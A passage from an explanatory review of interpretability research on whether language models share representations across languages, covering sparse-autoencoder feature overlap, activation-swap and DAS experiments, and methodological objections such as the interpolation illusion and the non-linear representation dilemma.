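| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |

In a fifth model, Phi-3-mini, languages shared 1 to 17 per cent of their active features. Gemma has by far the most overlap, yet swapping its features disturbed the output most often, partly because each swap involved about 115 features, compared with 7 in Llama. Bogdanov and Huang therefore compare models by the disturbance per swapped feature, and Gemma is no better than the others on that measure.

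The wrong-problem control is more informative. In 12 of 14 comparisons, values from the same problem in another language disturbed the output less than values from a different problem did. Gemma was one of the two exceptions. About 90 per cent of its active features were the same whatever the problem, so its high overlap across languages is poor evidence that it represents a problem's content in the same way in each. Bogdanov and Huang inspected the most widely shared features in the five models and found that many marked the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces an answer.

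They also trained a second kind of SAE, which they rewarded for giving similar features to the same problem in different languages. This raised the similarity between languages at nearly every layer, by as much as 0.67 in Llama on the CKA scale of 0 to 1. If the similarity had reflected how the model works, swaps should have become less disruptive. Swaps did become less disruptive in all 25 layers of the Qwen models, but in only 7 of 17 layers in Llama and none of the 16 in Gemma.

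Qian and Scherrer found a similar gap for features that represent the output language. They inserted states from successful translations into failing ones in Gemma 3 4B. At layers 15 and 16, the inserted state could switch the output to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked equally well. Content began to transfer at layer 17, but the choice of a specific language other than English did not transfer until around layer 24. The order was the same in a Qwen and a Llama model, though the stages were less distinct in Llama.

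At layers 24 and 25, fifty SAE features captured 91 to 95 per cent of the direction between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and between Ukrainian and Russian. Yet changing the features that the researchers had identified with each language did not switch the output from one language in each pair to the other.

The result was reversed for the switch to English. Fifty features captured only about half of the direction at layers 15 and 16. Adding the whole direction put 76 to 97 per cent of outputs into English by the layer where the switch began, while changing only those features put 0 to 5 per cent into English, the same as with no intervention. How well features represented a language therefore did not predict whether changing them would switch the output language.

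The failure with closely related languages is weaker evidence about the features than it first appears, because even inserting the entire state from a successful run switched only 6 to 7 per cent of outputs, compared with 0 to 3 per cent without any swap. Qian and Scherrer changed one layer at a time and only at the last token, so the choice between Norwegian and Swedish may depend on other tokens or on several layers together.

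### Objections to the swap experiments

DAS looks for a direction that produces the effect the researcher wants, so it might create the alignment it reports. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of method "what-then-where", because the researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm and then searches the network for a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a search that may use any transformation, however complicated, can match any network to any algorithm. A match found that way is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

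The usual defence is to allow only linear transformations, which makes a match much harder to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, although small networks sometimes do. The restriction is therefore reasonable, but it could miss variables stored non-linearly.

Even a single direction can overfit. Boguraev and colleagues trained each one on at most 400 examples, while a direction in the larger Llama model has 3,072 adjustable numbers. Their best evidence against overfitting is the test in other languages, because a direction that fitted chance patterns in the English examples would be unlikely to control agreement in Bulgarian.

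Another objection is that a swap can put the model into a state that no real sentence would produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can create an illusion. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is −1 for singular nouns and 1 for plurals, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the verb if it ever moved, but it is 0 for every ordinary sentence. DAS could settle on the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). Swapping a plural (1, 0) into a singular (−1, 0) along it gives:

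(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The model never uses the diagonal to represent grammatical number, but it appears to, because this swap sets the second number to 1 and changes the verb. Copying the whole state would have given (1, 0) and left the verb unchanged, so comparing the two kinds of swap can reveal the mistake.

This objection applies to the artificial feature values that Brinkmann and colleagues needed. It applies less to the single-source swaps of Dumas and colleagues, because each inserted state came from a real run, although it was placed among the states of a different sentence. Dumas and colleagues also used averaged states, which are artificial, but it would be odd for an unnatural state to make the correct translation more likely.

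Similar behaviour can come from separate mechanisms, which is the hardest objection to answer. Zhou and colleagues studied models that were each trained on a single language and shared no parameters or training text. The average CKA between models was 0.78 on translated sentences and 0.17 on randomly paired sentences. The researchers then fitted a rotation from the English model's embeddings to the German model's. When they inserted a rotated English state into the German model on a question asking for a capital city, the German model switched to the English model's answer in most cases.

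These two models cannot share a mechanism, yet a concept can be transferred between them. High similarity between languages, or even a successful swap after a fitted rotation, therefore shows that two representations correspond but not that they are the same. Swaps within a single model are stronger evidence when they need no rotation, because the later layers can use the other language's state unchanged.

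Those later layers could still handle each language separately. Boguraev and colleagues note that DAS finds a variable without revealing the whole mechanism around it. For instance, Arabic has a dual form besides singular and plural, and a direction learned from English would not show how a model handles the dual. Testing the same state in several tasks narrows the possible explanations. Dumas and colleagues also inserted their averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition, and the model's definitions were about as good as those it gave when asked directly. A procedure that only translated German words into Chinese ones could not have produced those definitions.
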